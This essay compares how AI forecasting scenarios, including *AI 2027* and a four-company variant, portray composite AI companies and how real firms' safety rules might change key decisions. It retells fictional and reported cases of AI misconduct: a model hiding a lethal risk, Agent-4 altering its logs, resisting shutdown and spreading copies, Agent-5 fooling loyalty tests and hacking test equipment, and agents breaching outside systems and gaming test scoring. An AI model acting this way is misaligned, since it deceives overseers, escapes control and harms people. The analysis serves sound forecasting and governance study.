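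Such a deal wouldn't require China to have only one developer. The Chinese government can already make companies register their exports, and it forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese roots. Representing China's developers by one company is therefore a reasonable simplification in a story about treaties, where the government does the negotiating. It is more misleading in a story about a race, because it gives one company the compute of a whole country.

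Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China America would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks this anxiety grows when people mistake ambitions for achievements. A reader who takes DeepCent for a description of China today similarly mistakes a forecast merger for one that has already happened. An author could guard against this by giving the merger its own date and probability and estimating how far behind the best Chinese company would be without it.

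## Writing in more than one leading company

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals mostly stay in the background until the government takes an interest in their data centres. Steven Veld named two of them and gave them active roles in the AI Futures Project's four-company scenario of January 2026. He wrote it during MATS, a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped him choose what happens. Several companies were contending for the lead at the time, and Veld assumed they still would be in 2027. He therefore put NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs only one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, and DeepCent more than six months behind.

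### How NeuroMorph and Elaris move the plot

Of the three American companies, OpenBrain starts with the most useful strength for the race. Its model is the best at research, so the company can use it to improve the next model. NeuroMorph's model is the best at coding, and Elaris's is the most reliable.

The companies then disagree about how their models should reason. Until this point, the models have reasoned in ordinary text that people can read, known as a chain of thought. OpenBrain gets Agent-3 to reason in "neuralese" instead, in which the model passes itself long lists of numbers that hold far more information than words but that nobody can read. NeuroMorph soon does the same. Elaris tries it but finds it harder to catch reward hacking, where a model earns high marks in training without doing what its trainers wanted. To protect its reputation, Elaris keeps using readable text and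 tries to make it more efficient. By July it is falling behind, despite an advantage in compute.

A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses drugs. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. The logs show that Neuro-2 had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers. NeuroMorph takes the model off the market, and Congress requires all the companies to submit their best models to the Department of Energy for testing.

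When NeuroMorph finds that this wasn't an isolated case, it raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris is at 7% and OpenBrain at 3%. If the three had equal amounts of compute, their combined safety share would rise from 4.7% to 6.3%, about twice OpenBrain's share. But OpenBrain is about to train the most dangerous model, and its share doesn't change. NeuroMorph's extra safety work can only help with other companies' models if those companies learn what NeuroMorph found out.

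In the story, NeuroMorph has improved its deception probes, which look for patterns inside a model that suggest it is being dishonest. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's latest research to train Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese without the bad behaviour Elaris saw before. Elaris therefore gives up readable reasoning after a few months, and can do so safely only because a competitor had an accident and spent money on the problem. Veld doesn't explain why NeuroMorph would let a rival use this research during a race, but it might be because the two chief executives are privately discussing a merger by then.

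The companies merge in October, after someone leaks the memo about Agent-4 to the press. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the new company, its chief executive becomes president, and Elara-3 becomes the only flagship model. The White House then orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Over a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its makers, but Agent-4 has already altered its own logs and tries to make Elara-3 look suspicious. The human experts can conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, but the President has it shut down.

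In November, American intelligence finds that China has moved ahead. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which now spends 20% of its compute on alignment and control.

### The same months in *AI 2027*

| Point in the story | *AI 2027* | Four-company scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | Rivals are three to nine months behind OpenBrain | NeuroMorph and Elaris are one month behind |
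| Early 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | China steals Agent-2 |
| Summer | Rivals' public models approach what OpenBrain had in January | A rival's model causes four deaths, and Congress acts |
| October | A committee of executives and officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4 | A rival's AI tests Agent-4, and the President decides |
| Agent-4's response to a shutdown | None, in the slowdown ending | It has already let China steal it, and then spreads copies of itself |
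| Use of the DPA | Rivals' compute goes to OpenBrain, in the slowdown ending | Most of OpenBrain's compute goes to a rival |
| Outcome | Humans stay in control or die, depending on the ending | Humans keep Earth and a quarter of space |

The October row depends most clearly on the number of companies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has only its own older models to check Agent-4 with, and because OpenBrain is alone at the front, the President can shut Agent-4 down only by giving up the lead. A second company with a model nearly as good would give the government another source of evidence about Agent-4 and the President somewhere else to send the compute.

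But Veld also changed how Agent-4 reacts, which he considers as important as the number of companies. Most of the plot after October results from this change. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies itself with DeepCent's AI, publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, more than a dozen of which accept. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones. The AIs then agree to divide up the universe and to build a new AI, Consensus-1, that will enforce both this bargain and a public arms control treaty.

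There are three smaller changes too. Veld makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI better at persuading people. He kept the 2027 dates because changing too much at once would "muddy the analysis", but five changes are already enough to do that. To try every combination of them, he would have to write 2⁵ = 32 stories. Even for the two main changes, he would need four:

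| | Agent-4 accepts the shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| One company leads | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Not written |
| Three companies are close | Not written | Four-company scenario |

The top-right story would probably be the more useful one to write. OpenBrain would have lost Agent-4 to China and would have to catch up using nothing better than Agent-3, which also turns out to be suspect in Veld's scenario. If humans did much worse in that story than in Veld's, that would be a reason to think the second American company had made the difference. In the bottom-left story, Elara-3 would replace Agent-4 without a crisis, and the story might end by November.

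The outcome depends heavily on the smaller changes. Elara-3 has to be trustworthy for anything to go right, and Veld admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. The government also has to take four deaths in a hospital seriously. One reader thought it wouldn't, and guessed that an AI would have to accidentally kill around 10,000 people first. If that reader is right, the second American company still exists in October, but there may be no order to test Agent-4.

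Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He also admitted that Agent-4's meek acceptance of its shutdown was a flaw in *AI 2027*.

Veld was surprised that his ending was so similar to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He had tried one version without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many countries' interests, but ran into problems with both. He wasn't sure whether this was a fact about the world or a lack of imagination. A simpler explanation may be that the last part of the story again has one American developer facing DeepCent, because Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October and OpenBrain loses most of its compute in November.

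### Whether more companies make things safer

Veld expects a close race to have three main effects. Companies will be more reluctant to slow down, they will release powerful models sooner because they need the money, and there will be a greater variety of powerful AIs.

He gives little weight to the reluctance to slow down, because OpenBrain spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in *AI 2027* and can't cut much more. This reasoning is questionable, since a company under pressure can also test its models for less time or ignore the results, and neither would change the share of compute it spends on alignment. People who worry about AI races mostly worry that competition makes everyone less careful, but in his story the competitor that changes its safety spending doubles it, so the scenario is weak evidence that close races are safe.

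Early release helps in the story, because the job losses and the hospital deaths prepare people to take the leaked memo seriously.

To illustrate the effect of variety, suppose each company independently has a 30% chance of ending up with an aligned AI.

| Companies | All AIs aligned | None aligned | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | – |
| 2 | 9% | 49% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 34.3% | 63% |
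| 4 | 0.8% | 24% | 75.2% |

With three companies, the chance that at least one AI is aligned rises from 30% to 65.7%, and the chance that at least one is misaligned rises from 70% to 97.3%. The most likely result is a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs, which is what Veld wrote about.

This is an improvement only if the aligned AIs win often enough when some AIs are aligned and others are not. With three companies, the overall chance of a good outcome is 2.7% plus 63% times the chance that the aligned side wins. This beats the single company's 30% only if the aligned side wins more than about 43% of the time. In general, if each company's chance of success is *p*, three companies are better than one when the aligned side wins more than (1 + *p*)/3 of the mixed cases. The threshold is therefore between a third and two-thirds, and it is higher when alignment is easier, because a single company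 is then more likely to succeed by itself.

Veld sees advantages for both aligned and misaligned AIs. An aligned AI's claim to be aligned is true, which should make it easier to prove than a lie, and the AI is likely to have human help. A misaligned AI can use weapons, crime and deception, and doesn't have to ask anyone's permission. It does especially well if attack is easier than defence in even one important area, such as biological weapons. In the story, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, yet they still get three-quarters of space by bargaining.

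The independence assumption is also too optimistic. Real companies use similar methods, hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, so if one fails at alignment, the others probably will too. If their results always matched, three companies would be no safer than one. Elara-3 is aligned partly because of NeuroMorph's research.

### A plot that needs one company far ahead

Some stories only work if the leading company has no close rivals. One is AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Alex Kastner wrote in October 2025. The team's guesses ranged from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over.

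Kastner's story assumes that developers can give their AIs the goals they want, that other people can't reliably check those goals, that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the chief executive of a leading company wants power. He explains that one group would find it harder to act against government and civil society if several teams stayed close in capability. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the research he draws on, also considers the risk higher when one project is far more capable than its competitors.

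The company is again OpenBrain, and its chief executive is unnamed. In July 2027 he fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and in August he has it secretly train OpenBrain's AIs to be loyal to him. The government sets up an oversight committee soon afterwards, but Agent-4 and its successor, Agent-5, are already working for him. In early 2028, when OpenBrain is three to six months ahead, the President uses the DPA to shut down the rival projects and hand over their compute, but is a figurehead by the end of the scenario.

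The rivals' chief executives don't trust him, and they get one chance to stop him when they persuade the government to let their own AIs check Agent-5 for hidden loyalties. Agent-5 is so much more capable than those AIs that it recognises the tests, hides what they are looking for and hacks their equipment, so the tests find nothing. In Veld's story, where the lead is smaller, Elara-3 runs much the same kind of test on Agent-4 and gets an unclear result, which is enough for the President to act on. This difference is probably the best reason to think that the size of a lead matters, although Veld's more competent government also helps.

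The commanding lead matters less at the start of Kastner's plot. The chief executive corrupts the models inside his own company, where he controls access, and a rival one month behind wouldn't notice. Close rivals would matter later, when he needs the government to believe that only his AI is good enough. One reader asked Kastner for a version with two or three roughly equal companies, where only one or two of the leaders are power-hungry. That version would test the assumption of a commanding lead better than the original does.

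The invented name is more necessary here than in the other stories. Kastner says any resemblance to real people is coincidental, and that disclaimer would be hard to take seriously if the villain ran a company readers knew. He does, however, compare the adviser's job that the chief executive gets around 2029 to Elon Musk's role early in the second Trump administration.

### Concentration as a choice between scenarios

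An author can vary the number of leading companies across several stories. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, does this in five scenarios with two endings each. It charts the scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development.

An author who includes more than one leading company has to decide how concentrated the industry is before deciding which companies are in it, or whether to name them at all. The summary of one scenario, in which progress levels off, opens with models that "still fumble basic reasoning tasks" in 2026 and doesn't say who made them. Leaving the developers unnamed is reasonable in a story about technical limits that they all run into. It would work less well for Veld's plot, which depends on two companies making different choices.

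The axes alone can't isolate the effect of concentration. That would require two scenarios with about the same speed and similar politics, one concentrated and one not, and the Centre for Future Generations treats the positions on its chart as approximate. The scenarios are also not quite an independent check on the AI Futures Project's work, because the Centre collected informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team, though it also consulted its own panel of outside experts.

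### Many companies without a race

The AI Futures Project's recommendation, *AI 2040*, has far more companies in it than any of the group's forecasts. In the plan, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence by ten years. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide that the consultant Ryuta Hamamoto wrote with help from AI, nearly all AI research becomes public and governments limit how fast anyone can progress, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

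A company in this plan can't gain much by cutting corners. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities together, and a developer that reaches it early has to wait. Its rivals can see how it trains its models and raise the alarm if something looks wrong, which would make a plot like Kastner's much harder to carry out. AIs from different companies and countries also routinely monitor each other. In Veld's scenario, the government improvises a test of this kind during a crisis.

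Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, uses real names when he explains this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He expects existing companies to keep training the models and lists Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI as examples, but the plan doesn't depend on which of them is ahead. Hamamoto describes an alternative plan in which "the leading US lab" uses some of its lead to work on safety, without naming the company.

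Lifland has estimated how well several such plans would work if the United States tried them from early 2029:

| Plan | Who develops frontier AI | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Dozens of companies in many countries | About 6 years | 72% |
| B: sabotage China, including by physical attacks | One merged American project | About 3 years | 50% |
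| D: race | Competing companies | About 1 year | 25% |

He isn't confident in the exact numbers. The safest and the most dangerous plans in the table both have several developers, so the number of companies may matter less than how much time everyone has. But the table isn't conclusive, because the plans differ in many other ways, including how openly the companies do their research.

One reader doubted that a deal with China was compatible with private ownership of AI. The reader argued that governments have no reason to make the deal unless they believe superintelligence is coming and is this dangerous, and that if they do believe it, they won't leave superintelligence to private companies. The objection is serious for anyone writing a story with many companies and a strong government. The plan puts its own chance of happening at only 3–15%.

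### What each extra company costs

Veld's scenario is about 6,000 words long and covers 11 periods, at roughly 550 words each. With four companies, that leaves fewer than 140 words per company in each period, and less once governments are included. Veld keeps to this length by leaving companies out for long stretches. He also ends each period with a diagram showing who is ahead, and provides a summary of about 700 words for people who don't want to read the whole scenario.

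The story has 13 named AI models for readers to keep track of, including three from Elaris, three from NeuroMorph and four from OpenBrain. The number of relationships between companies also grows faster than the number of companies. Two companies have one relationship, four have six, and five have ten. Any of these might lead to a merger, a theft or a lawsuit, and the author has to know why most of them don't.

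The number of branches grows even faster. If one company faces three yes-or-no decisions, the story can go 2³ = 8 ways. If three companies face three each, it can go 2⁹ = 512 ways. Nobody writes all of these, so the author picks one path, and each decision on it is another chance to be wrong. An author who is 70% sure of one decision by each of three companies has only a 34% chance of getting all three right, if the decisions are independent.

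A new company is worth adding if it does something the others wouldn't and if somebody else's next move depends on it. Elaris clearly meets this test, because without it the President would have no other American AI to turn to. NeuroMorph is a less clear case. Veld could have had OpenBrain's model cause the hospital deaths, but then OpenBrain might have developed the better deception probes and caught Agent-4 much earlier. A fifth company that copied OpenBrain two months late would add four more relationships and change nothing, so it could stay in the background as one of the "others".

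## Checking what the composite leaves out about real companies

OpenBrain has one chief executive, one safety team and one attitude to its own rules, while the real companies it stands for differ in all three. The objection to composites is that they hide such differences, but companies differ in many ways that don't affect any plot. A hidden difference matters only if another company that might be in the lead would make a different decision in the plot, and the new outcome would last. If xAI would have released Agent-2 but the government would have blocked the release within a week, the public would end up without Agent-2 either way.

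An author who has already tried swapping Google or Anthropic into the story can make that check more thorough by testing one decision at a time:

1. Write down who makes the decision, what they know and what they stand to lose.
2. For each company that might lead, find out who would make the decision there, which rules would apply, and what the company did the last time something similar happened.
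3. If some company would decide differently, check whether a government or a rival would undo the difference.
4. If nobody would, describe the invented company more closely at this point, or write a branch.

In step 2, past conduct should count most, followed by written rules and then speeches. Past conduct is still an imperfect guide, because nobody has yet had to decide what to do about a model like Agent-4.

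Four decisions in *AI 2027* are worth testing. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in January 2027 and briefs the White House about it in February. In September its leaders treat the safety team's evidence against Agent-4 as inconclusive, and in October a committee votes on whether to keep using the model.

### Control, rules and ratings

The five American developers most likely to lead have different owners and different safety frameworks, the documents where a company explains how it will handle dangerous models.

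| Company | Who controls it | Safety framework | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust that can choose most of the board | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, with some outside review |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation that appoints the board | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | A Safety Advisory Group advises, but leaders can override it |
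| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders hold most of the votes | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Unclear, if executives want to go ahead |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Management; the framework gives the board no power over deployment |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Nobody in particular |

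The last two columns follow the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The OpenAI row may go out of date first, because Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after one of the incidents described below.

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports review past decisions to use models inside the company, and such internal use is the source of most of the danger in *AI 2027*. An outside reviewer has to examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. But the rewrite dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development when its safeguards are inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would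 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The documents that guide the companies' models differ in content. OpenAI's Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI's own rules at the top. Anthropic's constitution describes the values the company hopes its model Claude will have, and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Meta has promised a spec that covers accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion. As of June, xAI had published some of its models' standing instructions, but no spec.

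These differences probably wouldn't change any of the four decisions, because no company in the story can check whether its model has really adopted the document, but they could matter a lot after the vote. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Spec's vague wording seems to put OpenBrain's leaders at the top of the chain of command, and a few of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world. A model that had adopted a rule against illegitimate power grabs would be less useful to them.

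The Future of Life Institute also grades the companies. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the survey, but xAI didn't. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for the three areas closest to the decisions in the story.

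| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |

The five scores average 1.78, which would earn a C-. None of the five has that grade overall, so a composite built from the average would not resemble any of them.

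The companies differ most in governance, where the grades run from B to F. They differ least in existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade there, a D+. A composite therefore loses little in a story about a company with no good plan for controlling its AI, but it loses more in a story that depends on who at the company can overrule whom.

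The letter grades exaggerate some gaps between scores and hide others. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential and lets each expert decide how to weight each indicator, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. Some indicators also reward cooperation with the institute, such as answering its survey. Mistral, the French developer that came last of the nine companies in the index, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Above all, a grade describes a company's existing practices, so a scenario writer still has to work out what the company would do under pressure.

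### Withholding Agent-2

In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 or tell the public what it can do. The company cites the danger, but mostly wants to use the model for its own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that further training is still improving Agent-2 quickly, so OpenBrain has no particular reason to turn it into a product yet.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations, because criminals could have used it to find security holes, but it published what the model could do. Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. This alarmed leaders in finance, technology and government around the world. In the story, by contrast, most people outside the silo go on underestimating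 AI for months.

OpenAI also withheld a model in 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The public learned of this before the planned release date. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg. Google is harder to judge, but the critic who expected it to keep a much better model for internal use would presumably find it natural for Google to act like OpenBrain.

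xAI is the most likely exception. The experts who graded it found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision. If xAI were in the lead, it might well sell Agent-2 as soon as the model was ready.

The government might then intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model within days of its release. The Future of Life Institute identifies the model as Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards. NDTV instead describes the order as a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners, imposed by 12 June and lifted on 30 June. On either account, a company can't assume the government will let it release a dangerous model.

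Withholding the model therefore passes the test fairly well, but keeping it secret doesn't. If Anthropic led and behaved as it did with Mythos, Chinese spies would probably still steal Agent-2 in February, since they already know about it. But by October the public, Congress and America's allies would have had nine months to get used to the idea, and the leaked memo about Agent-4 would shock them less.

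### Briefing the White House

In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. It does this mainly out of self-interest, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it and might find out about the model anyway. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the White House can also help OpenBrain by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down its competitors.

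The companies' written rules wouldn't guarantee such a briefing. OpenAI had no written duty to notify any outside body if tests showed a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind's framework covers disclosure to governments only when a model reaches one of its danger thresholds and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". xAI tells employees they can report concerns about imminent threats to the relevant agencies, but this doesn't commit the company itself to reporting them.

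Still, OpenBrain's reasons would apply to any of the five. All of them have sought defence work, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use to do so. A company that hid a model like Agent-2 would risk losing its defence customers and perhaps provoking the President. The briefing would probably happen whichever company was in the lead.

The consequences of the briefing are less certain. In the story, the President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense. In October, the government expands that contract to create the Oversight Committee that votes on Agent-4. Anthropic might not have a contract to expand. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Pentagon later banned the company. xAI, by contrast,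 has committed to supplying the military "without ideological constraints".

If Anthropic led in October 2027 and the dispute were still unresolved, the White House would need another way to give its officials a say in the company's decisions. It could repeat the export-control order of June 2026, threaten to use the Defense Production Act, or offer a new contract. An order can stop a release, but it doesn't give officials a vote on how a company uses its model internally. The committee might therefore be formed later or have less power, even though the February briefing was much the same.

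### Treating the memo as inconclusive

By September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers have two main reasons to suspect Agent-4. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to, but the probes are known to raise false alarms. The researchers want to stop using Agent-4 until they understand it. The company's leaders are interested, but point out that the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

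Two companies could agree about this evidence and still decide differently. Suppose both companies' leaders initially see a 20% chance that Agent-4 is working against them, and the warning signs are six times as likely if it is as if it isn't. The odds go from 1:4 to 6:4, so the chance rises to 60%. A company that stops only when it is 90% sure would carry on, while one that stops at 10% would have stopped before anyone wrote the memo, because the initial 20% was already above its threshold.

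OpenBrain has already chosen the first approach. In April, the general attitude at the company is that its alignment techniques seem to work and that "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers". None of the real companies has published a rule that clearly settles where the burden would fall. The experts who graded their frameworks complained that the thresholds were rarely quantitative, which left it unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. A real company's response to the memo would therefore depend heavily on who read it.

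At Anthropic, the memo about Agent-4 would probably reach the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board, and many employees would see the unredacted risk report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend stopping Agent-4, but the company's leaders could overrule it. At Google DeepMind, it's unclear who could stop Agent-4 if the executives disagreed. At xAI, there might be no memo, since the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

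Leaks matter here too, because the memo reaches the public only when somebody gives it to the New York Times. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta had a reasonable policy on paper, but the experts criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. That doesn't make a leak at Meta unlikely, since people sometimes leak because they can't complain internally. OpenBrain pushes out employees who sympathise with AI safety for fear that they will leak, but somebody still leaks the memo.

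### The vote on Agent-4

The Oversight Committee, which consists of OpenBrain's leadership and several government employees, makes the last of the four decisions. Researchers argue both sides in front of it. The chief executive pretends to be neutral, but proposes a compromise that would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, and 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending.

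The two endings are therefore only two votes apart. *AI 2027* doesn't give the number of officials on the committee, so suppose there are four, alongside six people from the company. Suppose also that the officials split evenly and the company's six members decide independently. The result then depends heavily on what kind of people the company has put on the committee:

| Chance that each company member votes to continue | Committee continues | Tie | Committee slows down |
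|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 19% | 74% |
| 50% | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| 70% | 74% | 19% | 7% |

Independent voting is a poor assumption at a company that one person controls. At Meta, the six company members might well vote as Zuckerberg wished. If the officials split evenly, the result would be 8–2 for the side he chose. If all four officials wanted to stop and the company didn't, the vote would be 6–4 for continuing, the same as in the race ending. The government would then have to accept the result or use powers it held outside the committee.

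A company's rules on pausing might influence the vote, but the four leading companies' rules have become more similar. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. An executive who wanted to keep using Agent-4 because of DeepCent could cite such a policy.

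Under Anthropic's version, the company would consider pausing only with a significant lead, so the committee would have to decide whether two months is significant. At OpenBrain's speed, two months amounts to years of ordinary algorithmic progress. But the pause would use up the lead that justified it, and in the slowdown ending DeepCent has caught up by December.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote both endings, so they didn't have to predict the vote, and using a composite company does little harm to the story here. It is a bigger problem for a reader who wants to know which ending is more likely, because the answer could differ between Anthropic and Meta.

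### Whether competition makes companies alike

A defender of composites can reply that these differences won't last. If a cautious company slows down, a less cautious one takes the lead, and the story is then about that company. A company that wants to stay ahead has to behave like its rivals, whatever its founders believed. On this view, OpenBrain stands for whichever company is leading, and it hardly matters which one that is.

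The companies' weakened pledges and their change of mind about military work both support this reply. Even their calls for restraint are alike. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said that he would support a pause. In each case, the condition was that other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. OpenBrain goes first in the slowdown ending, but none of the three companies promised to do that.

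Employees at different companies also have similar worries. Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta were asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. An author can reasonably assume that any of these companies would have some staff like the worried researchers at OpenBrain.

The companies have also made similar mistakes. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered outside systems without authorisation during tests. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test was scoring them. Anthropic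 disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems.

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that got around a filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

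Anthropic's response was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, it announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and had pointed to the delay of Muse as an example of a company acting on its own.

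OpenAI's September pause is the hardest of these events to reconcile with the idea that the leader's position determines its behaviour. OpenAI is the company readers most often take OpenBrain for, it had close rivals, and no pledge obliged it to stop. Yet after what was, by one account, a fairly minor breach, it did something close to what OpenBrain's safety team asks for and doesn't get.

This is limited evidence, partly because OpenAI had already been through a public scandal by September, while OpenBrain's leaders have only a disputed memo. OpenAI and Anthropic might also have responded differently because their incidents were different. Anthropic might have paused as much as OpenAI if 700 of its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

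A pause would also delay more research in the story. In September 2027, OpenBrain makes about 100 weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress every two weeks. But if DeepCent is two months behind, a two-week pause uses up only about a quarter of the lead, so OpenBrain could copy OpenAI's August pause and still be ahead. Two weeks might not be long enough, though, to find out what was wrong with Agent-4.

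Competition seems to have made the companies' promises more alike than their behaviour in an emergency. That is bad for anyone relying on the promises, but it also means an author can't assume every leader would have ignored the memo.

### What to change in the story

The four decisions need different amounts of extra detail.

| Decision | Can a composite carry it? | What the author should add |
|---|---|---|
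| Withholding Agent-2 | Yes, though not the secrecy about it | Whether the company tells the public what the model can do |
| Briefing the White House | Yes | Which contract or law the government relies on afterwards |
| Treating the memo as inconclusive | No | Who decides, how sure they have to be, and how the company responded to earlier incidents |
| Voting on Agent-4 | Yes, while the story keeps both endings | Who holds the ten seats, and whether the company's members can defy their chief executive |

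The memo needs the most work, but even there the author doesn't have to name a real company. A second invented company would do, perhaps one that paused after an accident and survived the pause. The AI Futures Project included two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, in its later scenario. An author who wants to keep only OpenBrain could write the September meeting twice, once with a safety officer who can stop Agent-4 and once without.

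A real name becomes hard to avoid when the plot depends on something that has happened to only one company. If the scenario's leading company has lost a Pentagon contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, informed readers will recognise Anthropic whatever the author calls it. The author might as well use the real name, but then has to describe the rest of the company accurately too.

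## Scoring predictions about a company that does not exist

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue in 2026. Because OpenBrain is invented, anyone scoring the prediction must first choose a real company to compare it with, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a rule for picking one. Two scorers who choose differently can disagree about whether the prediction came true, even if they agree on every fact about the industry.

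### Three rules for choosing a referent

The simplest scoring method is the fixed-company rule, in which the author names one real company at publication and scores every prediction about the invented company against it. This usually lowers the forecast's score, because the author also has to be right about which company will matter. If the author names OpenAI but Anthropic does everything in the story, the forecast fails. But the score can be too high if the named company happens to be good at whatever the story measures. A company with a popular chatbot could match every revenue prediction while falling behind in research.

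Under the best-on-each-measure rule, the scorer takes the highest figure that any company has reached, separately for each prediction. This makes a prediction that something will reach a threshold more likely to count as correct, because any one of several companies can reach it. Suppose five companies each have a 40% chance of reaching a revenue target. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Real companies tend to do well or badly together, so the true figure would be lower, but it can't fall below 40%.

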